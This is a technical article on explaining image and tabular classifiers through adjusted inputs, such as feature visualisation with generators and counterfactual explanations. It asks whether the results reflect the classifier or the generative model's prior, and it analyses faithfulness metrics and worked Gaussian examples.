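# Do explanations that adjust a classifier's input show the classifier or the model that made them?

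## How a second model adjusts inputs for a classifier

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the rules by which they tell a fox from a dog, so anyone who wants to know those rules has to work them out afterwards. One family of methods changes an image little by little until the classifier gives it a high score for a chosen label. A researcher then examines the finished picture for signs of what the classifier responds to. In many of these methods, a second neural network, trained to produce realistic images, generates the picture. This makes the pictures much easier to read, but they then depend on both networks, and a viewer cannot tell from the picture alone which network is responsible for which part.

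The *explained network* is the trained classifier, or a single unit inside it, whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain. Its weights stay fixed. The *second model* is the network that produces the *adjusted input*, which is a picture.

### Changing pixels to excite a unit

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. The first layer receives the colour values of the pixels. The last layer of a classifier has one unit per label, and each unit's activation is the score for its label. CaffeNet, an early and heavily studied network, has eight layers. Its last layer has 1,000 units, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs.

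The gradient of an activation with respect to the image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) explains that the derivative for a pixel describes how to change that pixel's colour to increase the activation. If the entry for a pixel's red value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the activation by about 0.005. If the entry is negative, lowering the value raises the activation. Software computes all the entries together by backpropagation, working backwards from the unit to the pixels. Training uses the same calculation to change the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

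Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named this technique activation maximisation. They began with random pixels, computed the gradient, moved every pixel a small step in the direction that raised the activation, and repeated until the activation stopped rising by much. With $f(x)$ for the activation that image $x$ produces and $\eta$ for the step size, one step is

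$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

After each step they rescaled the image's pixel values so that their overall magnitude matched the average for real examples. Otherwise the activation could grow just because the image became more intense. Their networks were small and worked on handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. To their surprise, nine different random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern. The update has barely changed since, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the same one.

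Why build a picture at all, when one could look up the photographs that excite a unit most? Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, give several reasons, of which the most relevant here is ambiguity. If a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch. An image that starts as noise and changes only to raise the activation ought to settle the matter. Hopes for the method ran high. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) collects some of them, including a line by Olah and colleagues from 2018: "Feature visualization helps us answer what the network detects". (Feature visualisation is another name for activation maximisation.)

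Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to an ImageNet classifier. They maximised the raw score for a class minus a penalty on the squared pixel values. They used the raw score because classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with softmax, which compares each score with all the others. A search can therefore raise the probability of "fox" by lowering the score for "dog", without making the image any more fox-like. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image made to activate the unit for "hartebeest" will probably also activate the unit for "impala", because the two antelopes look alike, and so may not show what is distinctive about either. They favour the logarithm of the probability, which rises only when the score for a class rises relative to the others.

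### Why the search ends in noise

The plain version of the search fails to produce recognisable images on large classifiers. Following the gradient of CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit from random pixels produces an image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper but a person sees as fine-grained noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started instead from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added and ran the search until the network's confidence reached 99.99%, but most of the results were still unrecognisable.

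Their leading hypothesis is that a classifier learns to divide the space of all possible images among its labels, including the overwhelming majority that no camera would produce. The region labeled "lion" may be far larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy. An image deep inside that region, far from the boundary with any other label, can get a near-certain score without resembling a lion. A search that follows only the gradient can end up there because nothing keeps it near the photographs.

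A high score also doesn't require a whole object, only features that set one class apart from the rest. In the 2014 work, which used an evolutionary search rather than gradients, an image for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal. Many of the images repeated one pattern. When the researchers deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition was adding to the score.

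Depth also contributes to high-frequency noise. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises units inside an image generator, attributes much of it to sending gradients back through many convolutional blocks (groups of layers that scan an image for local patterns). Early layers gave clear images without special precautions.

The noise is in a sense a correct answer, since it excites the unit, but people cannot learn much from it. The first remedy was to add hand-made rules about what images look like, such as penalising extreme pixel values or abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, blurring the image a little at each step, or shifting and rotating it so that only sturdy patterns survive. These rules improve textures and colours, but a search for a bell pepper may still scatter several pieces of pepper across the picture. Nguyen and colleagues noticed two possible explanations.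 The network may never have learned the shape of a whole pepper, or it may have learned the shape, but adding another shiny green patch is easier than forming a whole pepper when the search alters pixels one by one. So even before anyone brought in a second network, people could mistake an effect of the search method for a property of the classifier.

### Bringing in a second model

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that a classifier estimates how probable a label is given an image, but not how probable the image itself is. A model that estimated both could discount images that look like nothing. They added that the generative models of the time did not scale to data like ImageNet. Within two years, some scaled well enough to be useful, and three kinds of network have since been used for this purpose.

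An autoencoder is two networks run one after the other. The encoder turns an image into a code, a list of numbers that is usually much shorter than the list of pixels, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training pushes the output to match the input. Erhan and colleagues write this as $g(h(x)) \approx x$, where $h$ is the encoder and $g$ is the decoder. Where the code has lost detail, the decoder fills it in from what it learned about images in general.

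A generator turns a code into an image, as a decoder does, but has no encoder. The best-known way to train one is in a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pairs the generator with a second network called a discriminator. The discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator is trained to make the discriminator err more often.

A diffusion model generates a new image by starting with random noise and repeatedly applying a denoiser, which removes some of the noise at each step. The denoiser learns by predicting the noise added to real images. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, works on the compressed codes of an autoencoder, also takes a text description as input, and decodes the final code into pixels.

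Each of these models has a *prior*: what it treats as a likely or possible input before the explained network has any influence. (Writers on the subject apply the word to the hand-made rules too.) With a second model $G$ in place, the search no longer touches the pixels directly. It looks for a code $z$ whose image the explained network responds to:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\;\big[\,f(G(z)) - \lambda R(z)\,\big]$$

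Here $G(z)$ is the image that the second model makes from the code $z$, $f$ is the activation or score under study, and $R(z)$ is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that keeps the code, and sometimes the image, within reasonable bounds. Most methods in this area use variations of this formula and differ mainly in what they allow to change.

### Three designs

The most direct design keeps the generator fixed and searches its codes. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator whose code has 4,096 numbers. The gradient passes from the unit back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code, and only the code changes. Their $R$ was a slight penalty on the size of the code, with $\lambda$ at 0.005. They also clipped each number in the code to a range typical of real images, which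 improved the pictures substantially.

A diffusion model can replace the generator. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) treats an entire run of Stable Diffusion as $G$. Its sampler adds no randomness during denoising, so the final image depends only on the starting noise and the text inputs, and the gradient can pass back through every denoising step to reach them. To visualise a unit, a vision-language model first lists the objects in the training images that activate the unit most. Stable Diffusion then generates images of each object, and the search starts from the object with the highest average activation. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over words. A frozen language model fills the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates images from the sentence, and the classifier's gradient adjusts a small set of numbers that influences which words fill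 the blanks. The user gets a readable prompt along with the images.

A different design uses the gradient to change the second model's own weights. An autoencoder reconstructs photographs, the frozen classifier receives the reconstructions, and training changes the autoencoder so that the classifier does better on them. Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018) trained the decoder of an autoencoder this way in *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, starting with an autoencoder that could already copy photographs well. In the formula above, this means searching over the weights of $G$, taking the codes from ordinary images, and averaging the objective over very many of those images. After training, a new photograph needs a single pass and no search.

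The remaining design steers a diffusion model while it samples. Augustin and colleagues complete a run, look at the result, revise the inputs and run again; a steered sampler corrects the half-finished image in the middle of one run. The nearest thing to a general formula is a step that Nguyen and colleagues set out in their 2019 survey for earlier image models:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2\frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \text{noise}$$

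The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards the label $y$, according to the classifier. The $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards images that are likely in general, and the noise keeps the results varied. In a steered diffusion model, the denoiser supplies the $\epsilon_2$ term. This procedure draws samples and does not strictly maximise anything, but it makes the same trade-off as before, with the log-probability of the label replacing $f$ and the likelihood of the image replacing the cost. Setting $\epsilon_2$ and the noise to zero gives the unconstrained search again, which produces static. If only $\epsilon_1$ is zero, the classifier has no influence on the samples the second model draws.

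### The grass under the lawn mower

Nguyen and colleagues open their 2016 paper with a version of the bird-and-branch puzzle. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass excites a unit, the photograph alone is not enough to tell whether the grass contributed. The image they built from scratch for CaffeNet's "lawn mower" unit also contains grass, which they argue is a reason to be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass as context.

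This argument would be good for a search over pixels. Leaving aside the cost term, such a search changes a pixel only if the change raises the activation, so grass that emerges from noise must have helped. A generator weakens the argument considerably, because one change to the code alters many pixels at once. This generator was trained on ImageNet photographs. If most of the lawn mowers in them stand on lawns, codes that produce a mower may well produce grass too, and the search could end on a green picture even if the grass did nothing to raise the unit's activation. One would expect the same image whether the unit responds to grass, the generator seldom produces a mower without grass, or both.

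Two details of the 2016 method make it harder to separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's. The generator was trained to reconstruct images from activations in CaffeNet's sixth layer, so when CaffeNet was also the network being explained, as it was by default, the generator had already learned from it. The researchers also chose the search settings that produced the best-looking images, though they reported no correlation between how strongly a unit was activated and how recognisable its image was.

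They were aware of the problem, and later in the same paper they ask whether such images reflect the neurons or the prior. The 2019 survey still lists the question as open and warns that a more powerful prior may increase the risk of misleading pictures. The answer affects which mistakes someone relying on the classifier should expect. If the unit responds to grass, the classifier may overlook a mower on a garage floor or report one on an empty lawn. If the generator supplied the grass, the picture gives no reason to expect either mistake.

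## What it means for an adjusted input to be faithful

Researchers have defined "faithful" in several ways. An adjusted input like the picture of the lawn mower on grass can be faithful to the classifier under one definition but not another.

### Three senses, and plausibility

The least demanding sense is *output agreement*, which means that the explained network gives the adjusted input the intended label. Many papers call this validity or fidelity. A counterfactual is a version of a given input, changed as little as possible, that the network labels differently. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, argue that methods that search for counterfactuals have output agreement by construction. The search runs on the explained network itself and succeeds only when that network gives the intended label. Tools such as LIME instead fit a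 simple stand-in to the network and explain the stand-in. Even if the stand-in matches the network on 99 cases out of 100, its explanation of the remaining case is misleading.

In a stronger sense, an adjusted input is faithful if it is *consistent with what the network has learned about the data*, meaning that it belongs to the range of inputs the network learned to associate with a label during training. For "lawn mower", that range might include mowers on grass, mowers anywhere, or patches of static.

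Another sense of faithfulness concerns the *internal path*, the pattern of activations an input produces across the network's layers. An adjusted input is faithful in this sense if its activations resemble those of ordinary images with the same label. Researchers can measure this resemblance at each layer.

*Plausibility* is separate from all of these. An adjusted input is plausible if it resembles real data of the target class, and one could judge that without running the network being explained.

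Each of the four can hold without the others. Output agreement alone is easy to get. For example, a network can label a handwritten nine a seven after changes too faint for a person to notice. The first layer receives almost the same numbers, so the internal path at least begins as a nine's path. The image may also be far from the inputs that the network associates most strongly with sevens.

Consistency can hold without output agreement if one measures it by the raw score for a label, as the method described below does. A patch of static may have a very high raw score for "hartebeest" and a slightly higher one for "impala". The network then labels it an impala, although few inputs score higher for "hartebeest". The static doesn't look like any photograph, and the activations it produces in the network's intermediate layers may also be unlike those of any photograph.

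An adjusted input's internal path can look right even when its label is wrong, its appearance is ruined and its raw score for the intended class is unremarkable. For example, a small network might feed a digit of 28 by 28 pixels into a first layer of 32 units. That layer computes only 32 weighted sums of the 784 pixel values, so there are at least 752 independent ways to change the image without changing those sums or any later activation. Within the limits on pixel values, such a change could ruin the appearance of a seven without altering its internal path. If the network narrowly mistakes that seven for a nine, its activations may still be close to those of ordinary sevens in every layer.

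Plausibility on its own is the most familiar case. Any photograph that the network gets badly wrong has it.

### Turning a nine into a seven

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, used a single handwritten digit to show that an adjusted input receiving the intended label from the classifier is weak evidence that it is faithful. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which each unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer, on the MNIST handwritten digits. It labelled more than 90% of test images correctly. They then took a nine that the network recognised and used three published methods to turn it into a seven.

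The method they call Wachter, after the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced it, changes the pixels directly. Let $x_0$ be the original image, $y^{+}$ the target label, $\ell$ a loss that is small when the network assigns that label confidently, and $d$ a distance. The method looks for the image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\ell(x',y^{+})+\lambda\,d(x',x_0)$$

The result was almost indistinguishable from the original nine. A 2021 method by Schut and colleagues also changes pixels, but it does so greedily, without penalizing distance from the original, and aims for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. Such inputs should be plausible if the network's confidence is well calibrated, but this network's was poorly calibrated, and the image looked like an adversarial example, an input built to fool a classifier.

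REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019, brings in a second model: a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder trained so that codes drawn at random also decode into realistic data. With $G$ for its decoder, REVISE keeps the VAE fixed and searches the codes:

$$\min_{z}\;\ell(G(z),y^{+})+\lambda\,d(G(z),x_0)$$

This search resembles the one Nguyen and colleagues ran through a fixed generator, but it starts from a given image and penalizes moving away from it. Every candidate is an image the decoder can produce, and the result looked far more like a seven than the other two did.

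The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a seven, so output agreement cannot rank them. Their looks favour REVISE, but the VAE is partly responsible for those looks. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore defined plausibility and faithfulness as separate properties. A counterfactual is plausible if it could be a draw from the true distribution of inputs in the target class:

$$x' \sim p(x\mid y^{+})$$

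It is faithful if it could be a draw from the distribution that the network itself associates with that class, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights:

$$x' \sim p_\theta(x\mid y^{+})$$

In one sense, an adjusted input, or counterfactual, is faithful if it is consistent with what the network has learned. Faithfulness and realism coincide if the network has learned the true distribution of the data. If it has learned something odd, its faithful counterfactuals ought to look odd too.

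### Drawing inputs from a classifier

Since an ordinary classifier does not estimate how probable an input is, $p_\theta(x\mid y^{+})$ has to come from somewhere else. Altmeyer and colleagues treat the classifier as an energy model. Such a model assigns every input a number, its energy, and counts inputs with low energy as probable. They take the energy to be the raw score for the target label, $f_{y^{+}}$, with its sign reversed:

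$$E_\theta(x\mid y^{+})=-f_{y^{+}}(x),\qquad p_\theta(x\mid y^{+})\propto e^{\,f_{y^{+}}(x)}$$

To draw samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts from a random input and repeats

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\phi}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j\mid y^{+})+\sigma r_j$$

where $r_j$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Because the energy is the negative of the score, the gradient term pushes the score up. Without the noise, this would be activation maximisation on the pixels. They ran 500 steps for each sample, with $\phi=2$ and $\sigma=0.01$, and on the real datasets drew ten samples $\hat{x}_i$ for each counterfactual. Its unfaithfulness is its average distance from them:

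$$\text{unfaith}(x')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{dist}(x',\hat{x}_i)$$

Implausibility uses the same formula with real examples of the target class in place of the samples. Lower is better for both measures. The distance is Euclidean for tabular data. For images, it is structural dissimilarity, which compares local patterns rather than individual pixels.

The team also built a method to produce faithful counterfactuals without a second model. ECCCo (energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals) solves

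$$\min_{x'}\;\ell(x',y^{+})+\lambda_1 d(x',x_0)+\lambda_2 E_\theta(x'\mid y^{+})+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are Wachter's. The third is meant to secure faithfulness by keeping the energy low. The last penalises uncertainty, which it measures with conformal prediction. This technique calibrates the network on held-out examples, then gives each input a set of labels that could reasonably apply. A large set signals uncertainty, so $\Omega$ grows with the size of the set. A variant, ECCCo+, runs the same search on a compressed version of the data.

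### Results with and without a second model

The clearest results come from comparing an ensemble of five MLPs with an ensemble of joint energy models (JEMs) on California Housing, a dataset of housing records. JEMs simultaneously learn to classify inputs and to generate realistic ones. Their training lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of inputs drawn by the Langevin procedure. The distances below cover only the counterfactuals that reached the target label, and the last column gives the share of attempts that did.

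| Network | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility | Reached target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP ensemble | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 100% |
| MLP ensemble | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 74% |
| MLP ensemble | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 100% |
| JEM ensemble | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 | 100% |
| JEM ensemble | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 | 62% |
| JEM ensemble | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 | 100% |

For the MLPs, ECCCo is the most faithful of the three and the least plausible, while REVISE is by far the most plausible. The difference of 0.27 between their unfaithfulness scores is more than three times the standard deviation across runs. For the JEMs, the difference disappears. This fits the definitions, because once a network has learned roughly what real data look like, inputs that suit the VAE also suit the network. So a second model need not reduce consistency, and whether it does depends on how much what it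 has learned about the data differs from what the network has learned. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, REVISE was even more faithful than ECCCo with the JEM ensemble, with unfaithfulness scores of 1.05 and 1.29 respectively over all attempts.

Although Wachter uses no second model, it scores slightly worse on faithfulness than REVISE for the MLPs. By this measure, adding the VAE did not reduce consistency compared with a plain search. REVISE scored worse only than a method that aims at low energy.

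The last column also matters because output agreement "by construction" covers only searches that succeed, and REVISE failed in about a quarter of its attempts on the MLPs. On another dataset, German Credit, it reached the target label 39% of the time. These searches may fail because the decoder has no output near the starting point that the network assigns the target label. The search settings may also contribute, since Altmeyer and colleagues saw better-looking digits from REVISE with larger steps.

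On MNIST the differences in faithfulness are tiny. For the MLP, ECCCo scores 0.243, Wachter 0.247 and REVISE 0.248, a spread of about 2%. The scores vary even less between runs, so the order is probably real. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, ECCCo and REVISE both score 0.248 and Wachter 0.249. Wachter's seven was a nine with invisible changes, while REVISE's was redrawn from scratch, so these nearly equal scores reflect almost none of the difference a person would notice.

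The implausibility scores for images also don't match how the images look to people. Schut's method has the lowest score on LeNet-5, 0.289, but its images look adversarial and it reached the target label in about 1% of attempts. ECCCo+ scored slightly worse than REVISE on the digits, but its images looked much better to the researchers.

### What the sampler contributes

All the faithfulness scores depend on the sampled inputs. A short distance to the samples is evidence of faithfulness if they reflect what the network has learned. But if they mostly reflect how the sampler works, the scores have the same defect that the researchers criticise in REVISE, with a sampler in place of the VAE.

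The sampler's settings give some reason for concern. The Langevin procedure draws from $p_\theta$ only if the noise matches the step size. With $\phi=2$, that means $\sigma=\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, but the actual value was 0.01. If the steps were small, this mismatch would make the sampler draw from the intended density raised to the power $\phi/\sigma^2=20{,}000$, which leaves little besides its highest peaks. The procedure therefore behaves much like activation maximisation with a trace of noise, and on an ordinary classifier it would probably end in the same sort of static. Altmeyer and colleagues themselves call the sampler biased, and they took the settings from earlier work on energy models, where they are common. But the samples are better described as inputs that produce extreme responses in the network than as typical members of a learned class.

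A sample also depends on its starting point. The MLP in the MNIST benchmark had a single hidden layer of 32 units, so the 752 directions described earlier apply to it. The score does not change along these directions, so the gradient along them is zero and a sample keeps its random starting values, plus a drift with a standard deviation of about 0.22 after 500 steps, on a pixel scale from -1 to 1. The network therefore has no effect on most of the sample. Every method's images are being compared largely with leftover noise, which may be why the MNIST scores are so close together.

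Another problem would remain even with a perfect sampler. Adding the same quantity $g(x)$ to the raw scores of all labels leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Standard training depends only on those probabilities, so it never determines $g$, but the energy does depend on $g$. Two classifiers could therefore assign the same label probabilities to every input and still have different distributions $p_\theta(x\mid y^{+})$. For an ordinary MLP, part of what the sampler finds comes from a quantity that training did not determine. JEM training does constrain the energies, which makes the JEM results easier to interpret, but it uses the same kind of sampler that later provides the standard for judging faithfulness.

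Averaging distances can also give the best score to a point where no data lie. Suppose the real examples of a class form a ring of radius $R$. The empty centre is at distance $R$ from all of them, while a point on the ring has an average distance of $4R/\pi$, about $1.27R$, to the others, so the centre scores better. One of the synthetic datasets consists of two concentric rings. For the MLP on this dataset, REVISE's successful counterfactuals had an unfaithfulness of 0.01, against 0.71 for ECCCo. An average distance that small is possible only if the sampled inputs lie practically on top of one another and REVISE's outputs lie in the same spot, which may well be the middle of the inner ring. REVISE scored better here because the samples had collapsed, so the result isn't evidence that its VAE captured the network's behaviour especially well.

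The scale of the unfaithfulness scores is also uncertain. The researchers considered and dropped a variant called ECCCo-L1, which differs from ECCCo only in how it handles energy, so the two should be the same method when the energy term is switched off. On California Housing with the MLP ensemble, the versions without that term match to two decimals on implausibility, uncertainty, cost, sparsity and success rate, yet their unfaithfulness scores are 1.24 and 4.05. The counterfactuals appear to be the same, so the gap probably comes from how the researchers computed the score in each case.

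ECCCo minimises the same energy that the sampler minimises, and its entire advantage on California Housing comes from this energy term, the part of its objective closest to the metric. Without the energy term, its unfaithfulness is 4.03, almost the same as Wachter's 4.04. Without the conformal term, it is 3.70, almost the same as the full method's 3.69. The result is still informative, because the energy is a property of the explained network and no second model is involved. But ECCCo's lead shows mainly that inputs with low energy lie near other inputs with low energy. Showing that those inputs tell a user what the network will do with ordinary data would need separate evidence, such as correct predictions of its mistakes.

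### Revisions and rival definitions

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) changed how the network is trained instead of how explanations are generated, aiming to make its faithful counterfactuals plausible too. During training, their procedure repeatedly searches for counterfactuals, then raises their energy and lowers that of real examples. This search replaces Langevin sampling, and because the procedure acts directly on the raw scores, it reduces the freedom that standard training leaves in them. They dropped the conformal term because faithfulness had depended mainly on energy.

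They also added a second measure of implausibility, maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a whole set of counterfactuals with a set of real examples and is zero only if the two distributions match. Points clustered at the centre of a ring would no longer score well. Across nine datasets, the training lowered the older measure by about 16% on average and the new one by about 25%. On the concentric rings, the reductions were 59% and 94%. On MNIST, the older measure fell by 6% and the new one was too noisy to interpret. ECCCo worked better inside the training procedure than REVISE, whose outputs, they note, depend on the quality of the VAE. However, their main results treat ECCCo's counterfactuals as faithful and measure how plausible they become, so the results do not test whether low energy is the right standard of faithfulness.

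In his dissertation, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer calls the pursuit of plausibility "at all costs" a misguided paradigm. Much current work still starts from plausibility. *CounterFlow* (2026) uses a second model to approximate the distribution of real data for each label and draws its counterfactuals from that distribution. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) makes plausibility part of faithfulness. It defines a counterfactual as faithful only if it is a realistic image, if realistic images very close to it get the same label, and if the change from the original is at right angles to the local decision boundary. Under this definition, a counterfactual made of static could not be faithful, even if it accurately described the behaviour of a network that responds strongly to static. This is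 reasonable for someone who wants advice on how to get a different decision, since static is no use to them, but it is a poor fit for someone who wants to find out what is wrong with a network.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) uses a stricter form of output agreement. It measures how often counterfactuals change the classifier's label, and how often they also change the label in a copy distilled from the classifier with a different random start. It rates counterfactuals as more faithful the more often the change carries over to the copy. This filters out changes that exploit quirks of one set of weights. But those quirks are part of the classifier being explained, and if it relies on one of them, an explanation that reveals it scores lower.

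A high faithfulness score is weak evidence that the second model, or generator, represents the data well, so the generator's fit needs a separate test. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains time-series classifiers, lets users choose a generator, from a simple statistical model to a diffusion model. It warns that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while weakening the contrast the measure relies on, between inputs that resemble real data and inputs that do not. A direct check of the generator tested whether held-out observations fell within its predicted ranges as often as they should. The generator's uncertainty estimates were wrong on exactly the groups of data where the explanations had scored as most faithful.

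## How the second model's prior enters the result

Nobody can tell from the picture of a lawn mower whether the grass came from the classifier or the generator. In simple cases, though, one can calculate how much each contributed, and sometimes subtract the generator's share.

### A soft pull and a hard limit

A steered diffusion model combines two probabilities. The second model supplies its prior, $p(x)$, and the classifier supplies $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given the image $x$. Roughly speaking, the sampler draws from

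$$p_s(x\mid y)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^{s}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the guidance. At $s=0$ the classifier drops out and the samples come from the prior alone. At $s=1$ the formula is Bayes' rule. Larger values favour images that the classifier labels with more confidence. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient then splits in two:

$$\nabla_x\log p_s(x\mid y)=\underbrace{\nabla_x\log p(x)}_{\text{second model}}+\;s\,\underbrace{\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)}_{\text{classifier}}$$

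This is the same step as in Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey, with $s$ as the ratio of $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_2$. The step adds the two terms at every pixel, and the finished image contains only their sum.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, give the version that a sampler applies at each denoising step. The diffusion model proposes a Gaussian distribution for the slightly less noisy image, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and guidance moves the mean to

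$$\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x}\log p(y\mid x)$$

So the second model's covariance multiplies the classifier's gradient before it reaches the image. Many diffusion models use a covariance that only rescales each pixel separately. Links between pixels then enter one step later, when the denoiser takes in the altered image and predicts all the pixels afresh. (For values of $s$ other than 1, running these steps only approximates the distribution above.)

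In this formula, a strong enough classifier term can outweigh the prior. Suppose the second model rates a mower on a lawn 1,000 times as likely as a mower on concrete, while the classifier gives "lawn mower" a probability of 0.5 on the lawn and 0.99 on concrete. At $s=1$, the sampler is still about 500 times as likely to draw the mower on the lawn. Each further unit of $s$ roughly doubles the odds of drawing the one on concrete, and the two pictures are equally likely at about $s=10$.

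A fixed generator instead sets a hard limit on which images the search can reach. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A generator with a code of 4,096 numbers can reach at most a 4,096-dimensional surface in that space, so almost every possible image lies outside its range. If no code produces a mower on concrete, the search never tries such an image, whatever the classifier's score for it or the setting of $\lambda$. The absence of concrete from the result is then no evidence about how the classifier treats concrete.

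### A feature the classifier never uses

A much smaller example allows an exact answer. Replace the image with two numbers: $x_1$ for how much mower there is and $x_2$ for how much grass. In the data both have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.8. The second model has learned this distribution perfectly, as a Gaussian with covariance

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

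The classifier's score is $a x_1$, with $a$ positive, so grass has no effect on it whatsoever. The adjusted input is the point that maximises the score plus the log prior. Leaving out a constant, that sum is

$$a x_1-\tfrac12 x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x \;=\; a x_1-\tfrac12 x_1^2-\frac{(x_2-0.8x_1)^2}{0.72}$$

Grass appears only in the last term, which comes from the prior, and that term is at its best when $x_2=0.8x_1$. What remains peaks at $x_1=a$. The answer is therefore

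$$x^{*}=(a,\;0.8a)$$

With $a=2$ the adjusted input is $(2, 1.6)$. The classifier gives the same score to the point $(2, 0)$, a mower with an average amount of grass. But that point is 35 times less likely under the prior, so the search adds the grass.

Stronger guidance doesn't suppress the prior here. Multiplying the score by $s$ moves the answer to $(sa, 0.8sa)$, which has more mower and proportionally more grass. Sampling instead of maximising gives points scattered around the same place. The same reasoning applies beyond Gaussians. When the classifier assigns two images the same probability, $p(y\mid x)^s$ is the same for both, so their relative probability depends only on the prior, however large $s$ is. Stronger guidance could bring out the concrete in the earlier example only because that classifier preferred concrete.

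### Recovering the classifier's part

For any linear score $w^{\top}x$, the same calculation gives

$$x^{*}=\Sigma w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}x^{*}$$

An analyst who knows $\Sigma$ and can invert it can completely remove the prior's contribution. Applying the inverse to $(2, 1.6)$ gives $(2, 0)$, which removes the grass from the explanation.

This depends on knowing the covariance well. If the analyst believes the correlation is 0.7 when the second model uses 0.8, the same calculation returns weights of about $(1.73, 0.39)$, and the classifier wrongly appears to use grass. Small errors matter more as the features become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, the adjusted input is $(2, 1.98)$, and misreading its second number as 1.99 changes the recovered weights from $(2, 0)$ to about $(1.50, 0.50)$.

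No one has a usable $\Sigma$ for photographs, but the diffusion model's estimate of $\nabla\log p(x)$ can play a similar role. At a maximum, the two parts of the gradient cancel, so this estimate reveals the classifier's gradient at that one image. This has limited use because anyone with access to the classifier can compute its gradient directly by backpropagation. For an image classifier, the result is often the fine-grained noise that led researchers to use a second model.

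At a correlation of exactly 1, it is impossible to recover the classifier's weights from the adjusted inputs. The data then lie on the line $x_1=x_2$, the covariance has no inverse, and the second model can produce only points of the form $(z,z)$. A classifier with weights $(w_1,w_2)$ gives such a point the score $(w_1+w_2)z$, and the search ends at $z=w_1+w_2$. A classifier that uses only mowers, with weights $(a,0)$, therefore leads to $(a,a)$, as does one that uses only grass, with weights $(0,a)$, and any mixture whose weights add up to $a$. These classifiers agree at every point the search can reach, so changing the starting point or the guidance strength, or producing more adjusted inputs, won't separate them. Telling them apart requires an input off the line, such as a mower on concrete.

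### A proof for uncorrelated data

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, reached a more encouraging result in a similar setting. They train a generator specifically to explain one classifier. Its code has two parts: factors $\alpha$, which should influence the classifier's output $Y$, and factors $\beta$, which only help to reproduce the data. Training maximises

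$$I(\alpha;Y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}$$

The first term is the mutual information between $\alpha$ and the output, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. $\mathcal{D}$ measures how closely the generated data match the real data. Their linear analysis uses a single $\alpha$ factor and a classifier that depends on $w^{\top}x$. They proved that for any positive $\lambda$, the best $\alpha$ moves the input exactly along $w$, while the $\beta$ factors move it at right angles to $w$. The explanation therefore shows only the classifier's weights.

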